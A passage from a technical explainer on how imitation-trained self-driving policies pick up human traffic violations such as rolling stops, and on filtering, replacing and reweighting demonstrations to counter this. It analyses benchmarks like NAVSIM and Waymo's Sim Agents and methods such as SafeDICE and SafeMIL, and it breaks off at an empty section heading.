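Those scenes might just be harder to judge. To check, the researchers measured how well the model predicted which candidates would leave the drivable area, since the filter had never changed those labels. Adjusting for this measure of difficulty barely reduced the gap in AUC between matched scenes, from 0.244 to 0.237.

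Retraining gives stronger evidence that the labels were partly to blame. Guo and colleagues trained the released model for 300 more steps, either on the published labels or on the original labels from before filtering, and repeated this three times. The AUC on the affected test scenes was 0.82 to 0.84 with the original labels, compared with 0.71 to 0.72 with the published ones. Even the higher scores are well below 0.98, but the model started from weights trained on the published labels, and the short retraining may not have fully undone their effect.

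With the filter off, the original labels also raised the model's lane-keeping score by 2.5 to 3.5 points in scenes where the human had failed a component, and by less than one point elsewhere. In the scenes with human failures, the model's paths were on average 5 to 8 centimeters farther from the human's, so it would have scored worse on displacement error.

The overall score did not change detectably. With the filter off, the three differences were −0.25, −0.21 and +0.10 points, all within the margin of error. One reason is that extended comfort fell by about 2.3 points on average, because the model's plans became less consistent from one moment to the next, while lane keeping rose by about 0.9. Each has a weight of only 2 in 16, so together they lower the total by roughly 0.2 points. A developer who looked only at the total would have had no reason to suspect the labels.

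Leaving the excused labels out of training, instead of marking them as passes, fits the idea behind the filter better, since a rule that can't be applied to a scene should produce no label for it. But in testing this raised lane keeping by only 0.2 to 0.3 points overall, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 for the original labels. Omitting a label doesn't correct what a model has already learned from it, so a model trained without the excused labels from the start might do better.

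Only one of these components, traffic lights, closely matches a traffic law that people commonly break, and for it the original labels made no detectable difference to the model's driving. The experiment therefore shows that a filter meant for evaluation can weaken what a model learns about a rule, but not that this filter has taught a car to break the law.

### When a benchmark should reproduce human violations

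A simulator used to test self-driving cars needs simulated drivers who behave like real ones, including bad ones. If every simulated driver stopped at every red light, a self-driving car that relied on others stopping would do well in the simulator but could be hit on a real road.

Waymo's Sim Agents challenge is a public competition to build traffic simulators with realistic agents, which *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines as agents that match the distribution of real-world driving. Some entrants designed their simulators to avoid collisions. Montali and colleagues describe this as trimming the tail of the distribution, because real traffic includes distracted drivers and close calls.

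Each entrant receives one second of recorded traffic and simulates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The evaluator measures how probable the recorded outcome was across those versions. For example, a car might run a red light in 8 of the 32 versions. If the recorded driver ran the light, the simulator scores 8/32, or 0.25. If the driver stopped, it scores 0.75. A simulator in which nobody runs red lights would score close to zero when the recorded driver ran one.

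The leaderboard on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page uses the 2025 version of the metrics, which added red-light running. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), collisions and leaving the road count for 25% each, and distance to the nearest object and time to collision for 10% each. Six other features, including speed, acceleration and red-light running, count for 5% each. There is no separate feature for stop signs, but a simulator that made every vehicle stop fully at them would score slightly lower on speed and acceleration.

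The challenge's score averaging can weaken the incentive to match human violation rates. Suppose each scene had one car, and drivers ran the light in 25% of scenes that the simulator couldn't tell apart. A simulator that matched this rate would average 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625, while one that never ran the light would average about 0.75. Averaging log probabilities would favor the matching rate, as cross-entropy does in training, but the challenge converts them back to probabilities before averaging over scenes. Real scenes contain many cars, and the size of this effect depends on how the evaluator pools them.

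A high score on traffic lights is also weak evidence that a simulator matches how people behave at red lights. SMART, one of the simulators on the leaderboard, scored 0.981 out of 1 for red-light running. But many vehicles in a scene never come near a red light, and a simulator gets those right automatically. Its vehicles could therefore run red lights noticeably more often than people do, and it would still score well.

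As in NAVSIM, errors in the recordings can be mistaken for human behavior. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse examined 5,000 scenes from the Waymo data and found that 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. She attributes the collisions almost entirely to labeling errors, since the dataset shows ordinary driving. She then scored a hypothetical policy that drove exactly like the recorded humans but never collided or left the road. Its score of 0.72 would have ranked it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

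That result is a problem for a simulator, which has no reason to reproduce crashes that never happened, and a more serious one for anyone who uses the score to choose a policy for a real car. The challenge applies the same imitation metrics to the simulated self-driving car as to the traffic around it, so a car that drove more lawfully than the recorded drivers could lose points. Cornelisse proposes scoring safety separately from human-likeness, with collisions and road departures as hard limits. A benchmark could treat traffic violations the same way when the policy is meant to drive a car, but a simulator of other drivers would still need to reproduce them.

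## Removing or replacing demonstrations that break the rules

The most direct way to keep a policy from inheriting rolling stops is to remove them from its training data, either by deleting the demonstrations that break the rule or by replacing them with ones that follow it. Deleting takes less work, but it also removes the lawful driving in those demonstrations and changes which situations the policy learns from.

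### How to filter a driving log

For stop signs, filtering has four steps:

1. Define the rule. For example, speed must fall below 0.2 meters per second somewhere in the last 3 meters before the line.
2. Run a rule monitor over every approach to a stop sign in the logs.
3. Drop the drives that fail, or trim out the part that breaks the rule.
4. Retrain the policy on the rest, starting from a network that never saw the deleted part.

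The monitor needs a map that shows each stop line and which road its sign governs. To check red lights, it also needs the state of the light that applies to the car when the car crosses. *RedLight-VLA* takes these facts from the car's own perception software, which saves manual labeling. However, a filter that relied on the same software would overlook every violation at a sign the software missed.

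Dropping every drive that contains a violation is rarely practical. If drivers stop fully at 38% of stop signs and each drive passes ten of them, only about one drive in 16,000 would have no violation. The real share would be higher, because some people stop nearly every time. Cutting out only the violation keeps far more data, but the cut must begin well before the stop line, because a policy that predicts the next four seconds learns the rolling stop from every example in which those four seconds include it.

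Developers already filter their logs, mostly for reasons other than rule-breaking. For an entry in a driving challenge, *AXE* (2026) describes removing clips with missing or inconsistent maps, and clips in which the car left the mapped drivable area. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the first version of the challenge's benchmark, removes scenes in which the human driver's path scores below 0.8 out of 1.

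A filter removes only the violations its rule measures. NAVSIM's original score did not cover traffic lights, so this filter missed the traffic-light failures that Guo and colleagues counted in the training scenes. They also found 20 scenes in which the human scored zero for at-fault collisions under the original score. The filter should have removed these scenes, because a zero for at-fault collisions makes the whole score zero.

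Demonstrations that break traffic law are easier to discard when people can drive the route again. *Learning a Decision Module by Imitating Driver's Control Behaviors* (2019) collected demonstrations from people driving a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, and kept only those that obeyed the traffic rules and contained no dangerous moves. No published study appears to have removed rolling stops from real driving logs and then measured what the retrained policy does at empty junctions.

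### False alarms

A monitor with bad inputs can raise many false alarms, and each one deletes a lawful demonstration. In *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 360,000 nine-second recordings of junctions with traffic lights. At least one vehicle ran a red light in 15.7% of them according to the dataset's original labels, but in 2.9% after the researchers corrected the labels.

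If the corrected labels are right, a filter that used the original labels would remove about 56,500 recordings, at least 46,000 of which contain no red-light running. The losses wouldn't be random. In one of the paper's examples, several stopped cars start moving and cross the stop line while the dataset shows a red left-turn signal. The light had almost certainly turned green, so the filter would delete good examples of starting at a green light.

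The 2.9% violation figure depends on the assumption that most drivers obey the lights, because Yan and colleagues use that assumption to infer each light's state from how the traffic moves. If a whole line of cars ran a red light, their method would tend to infer that the light was green. The method got 96% to 98% of the light states right at a simulated junction where the researchers knew the true states, but the simulated drivers there presumably obeyed the lights.

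In the original data, 71.7% of the traffic light states were missing or unknown, largely because the recording car's cameras capture only the lights that face it. This matters less for an end-to-end model, because it copies only the recording car's driver, whose own light is the one the cameras capture best.

A developer can reduce false alarms by loosening the rule. Yan and colleagues tried counting a crossing only if the light had been red for a minimum time, which they varied up to five seconds, and the measured violation rate fell as the minimum rose. But people who run red lights mostly do it just after the light changes, so a filter with a long grace period would leave the most common kind of real violation in the data.

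### What filtering does to the rest of the data

Suppose a log contains 1,000 approaches to stop signs. Drivers stop in 65% of the 400 approaches with cross-traffic and in 20% of the 600 without it. These are close to the rates observers recorded at the roadside.

| | With cross-traffic | Without cross-traffic | Total | Share without cross-traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All approaches | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
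| Full stops (kept) | 260 | 120 | 380 | 32% |
| Rolling stops (deleted) | 140 | 480 | 620 | 77% |

After filtering, every example at an empty junction contains a full stop. A well-trained policy should therefore learn to stop there, as the developer wanted, whichever loss is used to train it.

But the policy has to learn this from 120 examples instead of 600, because the filter deletes 80% of the approaches to empty junctions. It deletes only 35% of those with cross-traffic, so the policy gets the least practice where people break the rule most often. A developer could restore the original balance by counting each of the 120 examples several times, but that wouldn't bring back the junctions, weather and lighting in the deleted examples.

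Filtering would remove some junctions from the data entirely. If the log has ten approaches to a junction, all without cross-traffic, there is about an 11% chance that no driver stopped in any of them, so all ten would be removed. The policy would then have no example of how to approach that junction. It may generalize from other stop signs, or from the open road just before the removed segment, where drivers kept going.

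The monitor's mistakes also matter more at empty junctions, because rolling stops outnumber full stops there by four to one. If the monitor misses 5% of the rolling stops, 24 remain in the data alongside the 120 full stops. A policy that samples its actions in those proportions would still roll through one in six empty junctions.

Filtering also changes whose driving the policy copies. Suppose the log contains 100 approaches from each of two drivers, one who stops 80 times and one who stops 20 times. After filtering, the careful driver supplies 80% of the remaining data, so the policy will also copy more of that driver's other habits at junctions, such as how hard they brake and how long they wait. The filter wasn't meant to select for these habits, though copying them more may improve the policy.

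Some companies choose which drivers to train on. LongPort's *Li Auto wants to arm wrestle with Tesla* reports that the carmaker Li Auto says it trains on only 3% of its data, from drivers it calls "experienced". This is simpler than checking every approach to a junction. But experienced drivers may roll through empty junctions too, so developers still need to select examples of full stops, which Tesla may have done for version 12. Developers can also keep the rolling stops but give them less weight in training, which preserves more coverage than removing them but also more of the habit.

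### Learning to move off again

A car that stops correctly must also start again. Suppose every driver takes five seconds to approach the line, and those who stop wait six seconds if there is cross-traffic and one second if there isn't. The filter keeps all of the waiting, because only drivers who stopped waited, but it deletes most of the approaches, so time at rest rises from 25% of the data to 47%.

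At ten examples per second, that is 16,800 examples of a stationary car, and the car is about to move in only 380 of them. A policy that receives its own speed as an input could do well in training by learning that a stationary car stays stationary. This problem exists without filtering, but filtering nearly doubles the share of the data that teaches it. Anyone who trims the clips should also keep the seconds after each stop, or the training data will contain no examples of a driver pulling away.

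One remedy is to remove most of the frames in which the car is waiting, while keeping those in which it brakes or pulls away. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, did this by keeping the frames in which the demonstrator's target speed or path had changed since the previous frame, and a random 14% of the others. This cut their simulated dataset to 51% of its size. They trained for twice as many passes over the smaller dataset, and the driving score on a set of hard, secret test routes rose slightly, from 5.2 to 5.6 out of 100.

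### Replacing rolling stops with full stops

If a developer replaced each of the 620 rolling stops with a full stop at the same junction in the same traffic, the dataset would still have 1,000 approaches, 60% of them without cross-traffic.

Adding full stops without deleting the rolling ones works much less well. With all 480 rolling stops at empty junctions left in the log, the developer would need to add 9,000 full stops before a policy that samples its actions came to a full stop 95% of the time. Only 361 would be needed for a policy that always takes the most likely action, because it switches to full stops as soon as they are in the majority.

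The new demonstrations need matching camera images. While the car is still approaching the line, a developer can keep the recorded image and change only the path that the policy should predict from it. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) does something similar with NAVSIM's training scenes. It builds a pool of 256 high-scoring alternative paths for nearly every scene, then trains on the human's path and any alternatives that pass a further screening. A method like this can correct only what its score covers, and NAVSIM's score has no component for stop signs.

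If the path is changed so that the car stops at the line, the policy also needs images of the junction from that standstill. If the recorded driver rolled through, the camera never captured that view, so someone has to render it.

### Full stops in rendered scenes

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* tested this approach on AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, two driving models that take in camera images and text and output a path. The researchers rebuilt real junctions from the public nuScenes driving dataset as three-dimensional scenes so they could render camera views from new positions. If a junction had no usable stop sign, they inserted one. They also inserted a stop line if there was no usable one, unless a crosswalk's edge could serve instead.

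A rule-based program then drove through each scene. It stopped before the line, waited two seconds if the junction was empty, and otherwise waited until the last crossing car had passed. The researchers used the recorded human path instead of the program's only where the driver had made a complete stop for a real sign.

They trained each model for four rounds, with 250 new scenes in the first round and 200 in each later one. After every round they tested the model and generated more scenes of the kinds it still failed, and this loop is the "flywheel" of the title.

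To count as a stop, the predicted path had to contain two consecutive half-seconds in which the car moved less than 5 centimeters each, a speed below 0.1 meters per second. The bumper could be at most 30 centimeters over the line.

| Rate on held-out junctions | AutoVLA before | AutoVLA after | ReCogDrive before | ReCogDrive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops before the line | 0.100 | 0.897 | 0.000 | 0.667 |
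| Waits for cross-traffic to clear | 0.461 | 0.984 | 0.588 | 0.592 |
| Moves off again | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Brakes needlessly | 0.064 | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

AutoVLA and ReCogDrive both learned to stop, but only AutoVLA learned to wait for cross-traffic to clear. In about 41% of the tests with cross-traffic, ReCogDrive still planned to move forward by more than a meter before the last car had cleared. None of its predicted paths hit a crossing car, but a filter or benchmark that checked only for full stops would have missed these early starts.

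The last row comes from the scenes with the stop sign on the cross street, which test for needless stopping. The models also trained on scenes of this kind, which made up about a third of the new scenes in each round. Without such controls, a model can score well by braking everywhere. The researchers showed this in a separate task where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. When they removed the scenes without a pedestrian from ReCogDrive's training, the share of predictions that avoided a collision rose from 0.751 to 0.944. But in the scenes where nobody stepped out, the car covered only 22% of the distance the rule-based driver did, down from 67%.

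The stop-sign controls are somewhat weaker than the pedestrian ones. Each pedestrian scene is paired with one that differs only in the pedestrian, but the two kinds of stop-sign scene come from different junctions, so a model might tell them apart partly by something other than the sign.

The final test was also small, with only two junctions where the car had to stop and ten distinct approaches in total. ReCogDrive's stopping rate over the last three rounds was 0.659, 0.457 and 0.667, so its exact value is uncertain, but the rise from zero is much too large to dismiss.

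A bigger limitation is that the stop-sign test was open-loop. In the pedestrian task, the same kind of training improved AutoVLA's open-loop predictions but made it drive worse when it controlled the simulated car. It hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36%, and the rate fell to 12% only after two further rounds of closed-loop training. The stop-sign models had no closed-loop training, and the tests on a real vehicle covered only the pedestrian task.

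The models' low initial stopping rates don't prove that they had inherited rolling stops from people. Where the researchers inserted a sign, the recorded driver was right to keep going because there was no sign on the real road. A model that drove on might have failed to detect an unfamiliar object in a rendered image, or recognized a type of junction where people don't stop. Separate initial rates for real and inserted signs would help, because the rendering would be a less likely explanation if a model failed to stop at both equally often.

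The new examples also can't make up the whole training set. When the researchers trained ReCogDrive for the pedestrian task without the original driving data, its error on ordinary driving rose by 41%. When half the data came from the original logs, it rose by only 4%. They used the same half-and-half mixture for stop signs. But the original logs contain whatever rolling stops the human drivers made, and the researchers describe no step to remove them. To get rid of the habit, a developer would probably need to filter the old data as well as add the new.

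### Rule-following examples for 34 traffic signs

In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) replaced demonstrations on a larger scale, in a simulator with road layouts from Moscow. They wrote an automatic checker for each of 34 traffic signs and designed scenes in which obeying the sign takes some effort. In some, for example, the shortest route to the destination runs through a street the car may not enter.

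The main measure is the share of runs in which the car both obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Eight standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. After fine-tuning on rule-following examples, the score of one of them, the imitation-trained PlanT-2, rose from 5.9% to 72.3%.

To make those examples, the researchers gave the eight planners hard constraints, such as braking before a stop line. They ran all eight in every training scene and kept only runs that reached the destination without breaking the rule, then chose up to two per scene for speed and comfort. This is still a filter, but a simulator allows another attempt after a failed run. However, each new attempt used a different version of the scene, so the hardest versions probably dropped out, much as junctions where nobody stops drop out of a filtered log.

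The 66-point gain can't all be credited to better demonstrations. The original PlanT-2 had no explicit information about the signs, so its 5.9% score is weak evidence of inherited habits. Smirnova and colleagues gave the fine-tuned version each sign's type and posted value as new inputs. When they hid the sign type from the finished model, its score fell from 72.8% to 15.4% on a sample of the scenes, so it was clearly using that information. They didn't train a version with the new inputs on ordinary demonstrations, which would have shown how much the better demonstrations contributed.

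The fine-tuned planner broke the target rule in only 3.4% of runs. In most of its failures, it obeyed the sign but crashed, left the road or otherwise failed to arrive. It received the signs as data instead of having to find them in camera images, so a complete driving system would probably do worse.

### Demonstrations that the learner can follow

Demonstrations that break no rules can still train a policy badly. Zimmerlin and colleagues produced their training data in CARLA with a rule-based program that, by default, slowed down for pedestrians who were about to step into the road, even when a parked vehicle still hid them. They adjusted the program to brake later and more sharply, so that it stopped about 4 meters from a pedestrian in plain view. Policies trained on the new demonstrations hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the program's own collision rate had not changed.

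Zimmerlin and colleagues think the later braking helped because it gave the policy a clear cause to learn from, a person visible directly ahead. In the original demonstrations, the car slowed for somebody who often wasn't visible to the policy, which created an imitation gap.

The same applies to a program that makes full stops. If its map shows a stop sign around the bend, it may start braking before the sign appears in the camera images, so the images would not show the policy's reason for braking. The flywheel researchers guarded against this by keeping a scene only if a detector could find the sign in the forward camera images at several points on the approach.

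Speed limits are harder to handle this way, because a car may pass a sign long before the limit matters. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulated demonstrations, the program drove at the posted limit or the typical speed of nearby vehicles, whichever was lower. This gives the policy a visible cue, the surrounding traffic, when the sign is out of view. The demonstrations also stay lawful, because the program never exceeds the limit to keep up with traffic.

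It is less clear how well a program's driving mixes with people's. When Nguyen and colleagues trained models for real-world benchmarks, they used their simulated data only to teach perception and took all the driving from human recordings, because the two styles of driving didn't match. A developer who replaces only the rolling stops would mix the two styles within a single drive, with a person driving up to the junction and a program driving across it.

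## Reweighting demonstrations and learning from labeled bad examples

A developer can keep every recording, rather than deleting or replacing the rolling stops, and change how much each one counts in training. The policy still trains on the junctions, weather and traffic in the rolling-stop recordings, but those recordings have less influence on what it does at the stop line. For stop signs, the developer can use a rule monitor to choose which recordings get more weight. Other bad driving, such as going too fast for the weather, is hard to define with a rule, so researchers have developed methods for learning what to avoid from a small set of labeled examples.

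### How large the weights must be

Weighted cloning multiplies each example's penalty by a weight wᵢ:

minimize over θ:  Σᵢ wᵢ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ)) / Σᵢ wᵢ

*Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) shows that several imitation methods are versions of this loss with different weights. Ordinary cloning gives every example a weight of 1, and filtering gives some examples a weight of 0.

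Suppose drivers stop fully in a share p of the approaches to empty junctions. The developer gives each of those approaches a weight w and leaves the rolling stops at 1. Full stops then make up a share q of the total weight:

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Solving for w gives the weight needed to reach a chosen q:

w = q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

Raising the share of full stops from 20% to 99% requires giving each one a weight of 0.99 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.01) = 396, if every other example has a weight of 1. If drivers fully stopped only 0.5% of the time, as Tesla has claimed, the weight would have to be about 19,700.

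These weights apply to a policy that samples its actions. A policy that always takes the most likely action would switch to full stops at any weight above 4 if p is 20%, or above 199 if p is 0.5%. If p is 20% and the other drivers roll through at 5 mph, a policy trained on squared error would need a weight of about 14 to slow below 0.5 meters per second.

Giving every full stop the same weight also has uneven effects. With the New Zealand stopping rates and a weight of 100, a policy that samples its actions would stop 99.5% of the time when there is cross-traffic and 95% of the time when there isn't. Most of the remaining rolling stops would be at junctions without cross-traffic. If no driver in the logs ever stopped in a given situation, p is zero and no weight can help.

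### Effective sample size

Large weights make training depend on a small number of examples. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

This is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would have the same variance. If the penalties on different approaches vary independently with variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². An unweighted average of n examples has variance σ²/n, so setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

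The table uses a log with 600 approaches to empty junctions, 120 of which are full stops.

| Weight on each full stop | Full stops' share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 600 |
| 4 | 50% | 384 |
| 15 | 79% | 189 |
| 76 | 95% | 133 |
| 396 | 99% | 122 |

At a weight of 396, the effective sample size is only two more than the 120 examples that would remain if the developer deleted every rolling stop. Extreme weighting therefore has nearly the same effect as filtering and loses most of the variety it was meant to preserve. If only three of the 600 approaches (0.5%) were full stops, a weight of 19,700 would give an effective sample size of about three.

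This matters much less to a company with a huge driving log. Even if only 0.5% of approaches end in a full stop, a million approaches would include 5,000 full stops, which may be enough. A developer can also apply the weights only to the last few seconds before the stop line, so that the rest of each drive counts in full.

Extreme weights can also make training unstable, because networks learn from small random batches of examples. If 0.5% of approaches are full stops, about half of all batches of 128 contain none. In a batch with exactly one, a weight of 19,700 gives that approach about 155 times as much influence as the other 127 combined. The usual remedy is to sample full stops more often and give each one a normal weight. This has the same effect on average and is steadier, but the network trains on the same few recordings repeatedly and may memorize them.

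Labeling errors also matter more when full stops are rare. Suppose the monitor mistakes 1% of rolling stops for full stops. If 20% of drivers make a full stop, giving each demonstration labeled as a full stop a weight of 396 leaves rolling stops with nearly 5% of the total weight, instead of the 1% they would have with correct labels. If only 0.5% make a full stop, mislabeled rolling stops outnumber real full stops two to one, so most of the extra weight goes to rolling stops.

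### RedLight-VLA

*RedLight-VLA*, a method that researchers at Qualcomm published in August 2026, reweights real driving logs on a much smaller scale. It addresses the scarcity of braking and starting in ordinary driving. In its dataset, hard braking appears in about 1.5% of frames and starting from rest in about 2.8%.

The method reads the weights from the path the human drove over the next five seconds. It checks that path against six triggers:

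| Group | Trigger | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Sustained braking | Slows harder than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second |
| Braking | Hard braking | Slows harder than 3.0 m/s² at any step |
| Braking | General slowing | Starts at 1 m/s or more and loses over 30% of its speed |
| Accelerating | Launch from rest | Starts below 1 m/s, then accelerates for a sustained period |
| Accelerating | Hard acceleration | Speeds up harder than 2.5 m/s² at any step |
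| Accelerating | Speed-up | Gains more than 2 m/s |

Rarer triggers have larger weights. If several triggers in one group apply, the example gets the largest of their weights. The method then multiplies the braking weight by the accelerating weight and caps the result at 15. If no triggers apply, the example has a weight of 1.

Multiplying the penalties by these weights would make the total loss larger, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate. The researchers therefore divide every weight by the batch average. In a batch with nine ordinary examples of weight 1 and one rare example of weight 15, the average is 2.4. After the division, the rare example gets a weight of 6.25 and the ordinary ones get about 0.42. If all ten have the same penalty, the rare example's share of the loss rises from 10% to 62.5%.

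The second part of the method adds supervision on traffic lights and stop lines. It adds three blank slots to the input sequence of the model's language network, and small additional networks read those slots to predict whether a light applies to the car, whether it is red or green, and where the nearest stop line is. The car's perception software supplies the labels. With this supervision alone, the predictions matched the labels 95.3% of the time on whether a relevant light was present and 93.7% of the time on its color. These results show that the network contains this information, but not that it uses the information to plan the path.

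The researchers tested the models open-loop:

| Model | Overshoots at red | False stops at green | Error in speed at the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s |
| Light and stop-line supervision only | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s |
| Supervision and reweighting | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s |

The combined method reduced red-light overshoots by half a percentage point but increased false stops at green by 0.7 points. Supervision alone reduced overshoots by the same amount, so the results give no evidence that reweighting made the model more likely to obey a red light. The researchers did not report these measures for reweighting alone. Reweighting seems to have helped the model match the human's speed at the line, although there are no margins of error for any of these figures.

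The overshoot measure counts a predicted path only if it crosses the line and the recorded human stayed behind it, so the measure can't detect inherited violations. The COMPACT-VA test has the same limitation because it used only clips where the human stopped.

The bigger limitation for inherited violations is that the triggers measure braking and acceleration, not legality. The general-slowing trigger applies to a driver who stops at a stop sign, but also to one who slows from 10 to 2 meters per second, an 80% drop, and rolls through. If both examples get a weight of 10, full stops still make up 20% of the total, and the policy learns the same mixture with more emphasis. The launch trigger favors drivers who came to rest, but it also treats a car rolling at 0.9 meters per second as stopped.

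A developer could add a legality factor, because new factors can multiply the existing ones. But if braking had already brought an example's weight to the cap of 15, the new factor would have no effect. Even without a braking weight, the cap would limit full stops to 79% of the total training weight if they started at 20%, or to 7% if they started at 0.5%. The researchers suggest a weight that depends on the rule in force, but their example emphasizes starting on green to reduce the false stops.

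### Learning weights from a few labeled examples

A network can learn to assign the weights if someone labels a few examples. Xu, Zhan and colleagues start with a small set of good demonstrations and a large unlabeled set of good and bad ones. They train a discriminator, a network that estimates whether an example is like the good ones, and turn its output d into a weight.

An ordinary classifier would learn to give 1 to everything in the small set and 0 to everything in the large one, including the good driving there. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues use a corrected loss:

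η E_good[−log d] + E_mixed[−log(1 − d)] − η E_good[−log(1 − d)]

E means the average over a set, and η is the assumed share of good examples in the mixed data. The last term removes the penalty for recognizing good examples in the mixed set. If the small set contains only full stops and the mixed set contains 20% full stops, setting η to 0.2 gives the ideal answer, d = 1 for full stops and d = 0 for rolling ones. If the developer guesses 0.1, the best d for a full stop falls to 0.5.

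Each example in the mixed set gets a weight of 1/(1 − d), with d limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. The weights therefore range from 1.1 to 10, and the guess of 0.1 would cut a full stop's weight from 10 to 2. Even with a perfect discriminator, a full stop gets at most nine times the weight of a rolling stop. If full stops make up 20% of the mixed set, that raises their weighted share to 69%, but if they make up 0.5%, it raises it to only about 4%, and the rest must come from the small good set.

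Later researchers found other weaknesses. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that when the mixed examples greatly outnumber the good ones, the discriminator tends to become biased and the weights unreliable. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out that weighting examples by how closely they resemble the expert's wastes useful ones that look different. If all the labeled full stops came from Phoenix, for instance, a full stop on a snowy street in Boston might get little weight. The paper proposes weighting an action by whether it improves on what the policy currently does.

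### Starting from bad examples

Examples of what a car shouldn't do may be easier to collect. In *SafeDICE* (2023), Jang, Kim and colleagues start with a few non-preferred demonstrations, recordings labeled as behavior to avoid, and a large unlabeled set of both good and bad behavior. They suggest recordings from crashed cars as one source of labeled examples, but those would be a poor source of ordinary rolling stops, which rarely end in a crash.

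SafeDICE treats the unlabeled data as a mixture and subtracts the bad part:

preferred = (unlabeled − α × non-preferred) / (1 − α)

Each term is the frequency of an action in a given situation, and α is the share of bad behavior in the unlabeled data. Suppose the unlabeled drivers come to a full stop 20% of the time and the non-preferred drivers never do. If α is 0.8, subtracting removes all the rolling stops and leaves only full stops. If α is 0.6, half of what remains is rolling stops. If α is 0.9, the frequency of rolling stops becomes negative, which is impossible. SafeDICE chooses the largest α that leaves no frequency negative, which here is the correct value of 0.8. It then trains the policy with weighted cloning, using weights that reproduce the preferred frequencies.

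The calculation is more sensitive to errors in α when good behavior is rare. If only 0.5% of drivers stop, the correct α is 0.995, and with an estimate of 0.99, rolling stops would still make up half of the result. If 20% of drivers stop, an error of the same size would leave only about 2% rolling stops.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and making robots walk. It generally produced safer policies than the alternatives without making them much worse at the task. But all the demonstrations came from software agents, some trained to respect the safety limits and others not. The data therefore contained two distinct kinds of behavior, as the method assumes, whereas human driving includes everything from a full stop to a roll at 15 mph.

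*UNIQ* (2024) instead trains the policy to differ as much as possible from the undesired behavior. In driving, being different isn't enough, because a car that crosses the stop line at 30 mph is also very different from one that rolls across it at 5 mph. Jang and colleagues had warned that a simple version of this objective is unstable because the usual measure of difference between two policies has no upper limit.

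A comparison method in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) uses demonstrations labeled good or bad. It trains one discriminator on the good demonstrations and another on the bad ones, then uses the difference between their outputs. A developer with a working stop-sign monitor could label both kinds, but would also have less need to learn the labels.

### SafeMIL

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns a cost for each action from 50 non-preferred demonstrations and 200 unlabeled ones, without anyone marking when a bad demonstration went wrong.

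The method can't simply assume that an unlabeled demonstration is better than a non-preferred one, because it may be just as bad. It therefore compares groups, or "bags", of 128 short segments. A network assigns each action a cost between 0 and 1, and a bag's score S is the average total cost of its segments. Training minimizes

−log [exp(S_bad) / (exp(S_bad) + exp(S_unlabeled))]

which pushes the score of the non-preferred bag above that of the unlabeled one.

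If a share p of the unlabeled demonstrations are good, the chance that a bag of K demonstrations contains at least one good one is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 20%, the chance is 20% for a single demonstration, 83% for a bag of eight and almost 100% for a bag of 128. When p is 0.5%, even a bag of 128 has only a 47% chance.

One good demonstration also has little effect on the average of 128. If a rolling stop gets a penalty of 1 and a full stop gets 0, the expected difference between the two bags' scores is p. Larger bags make the averages less noisy but don't increase this difference. When p is 0.5%, an unrelated difference between the two sets could easily be larger. For example, if the bad examples all came from enforcement cameras, the network might learn to heavily penalize the junctions where those cameras stand.

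SafeMIL then trains a policy by behavior cloning on the unlabeled demonstrations, weighting each by exp(−C/β), where C is its total learned cost and β is 0.5. A demonstration whose total cost is 3 lower than another's gets about 400 times its weight. The weights can therefore be as extreme as those in the stop-sign example, with the same loss of effective sample size.

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks. In three, a walking or swimming robot should move as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit. In the other three, a robot navigates around hazards. In the table, a cost of 0 matches a reference policy trained with the true costs and rewards, and a negative cost means the agent was safer than that policy.

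| Task | Plain cloning | Best other method | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (speed limit) | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer (speed limit) | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant (speed limit) | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circle (navigation) | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Goal (navigation) | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Button (navigation) | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost in four of the six tasks, including all three with speed limits. It lost little performance there. The ant, for example, earned 0.95 of the reference policy's reward, compared with 1.00 under plain cloning. On the button task, SafeMIL was no safer than plain cloning.

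The paper also reports a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best competing method. That figure is hard to interpret because it is a ratio of costs, some of them negative, measured from an arbitrary zero. The differences in the table are more informative.

The data also made the problem easier than it would be on the road, because the good and bad demonstrations were much easier to tell apart than a full stop and a 2 mph roll. The researchers took the good demonstrations from the quarter with the lowest cost and the bad ones from the quarter with the highest, and left out the middle half. In the walker task, the good demonstrations had an average cost of about 12, and the bad ones about 325.

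### OSIL

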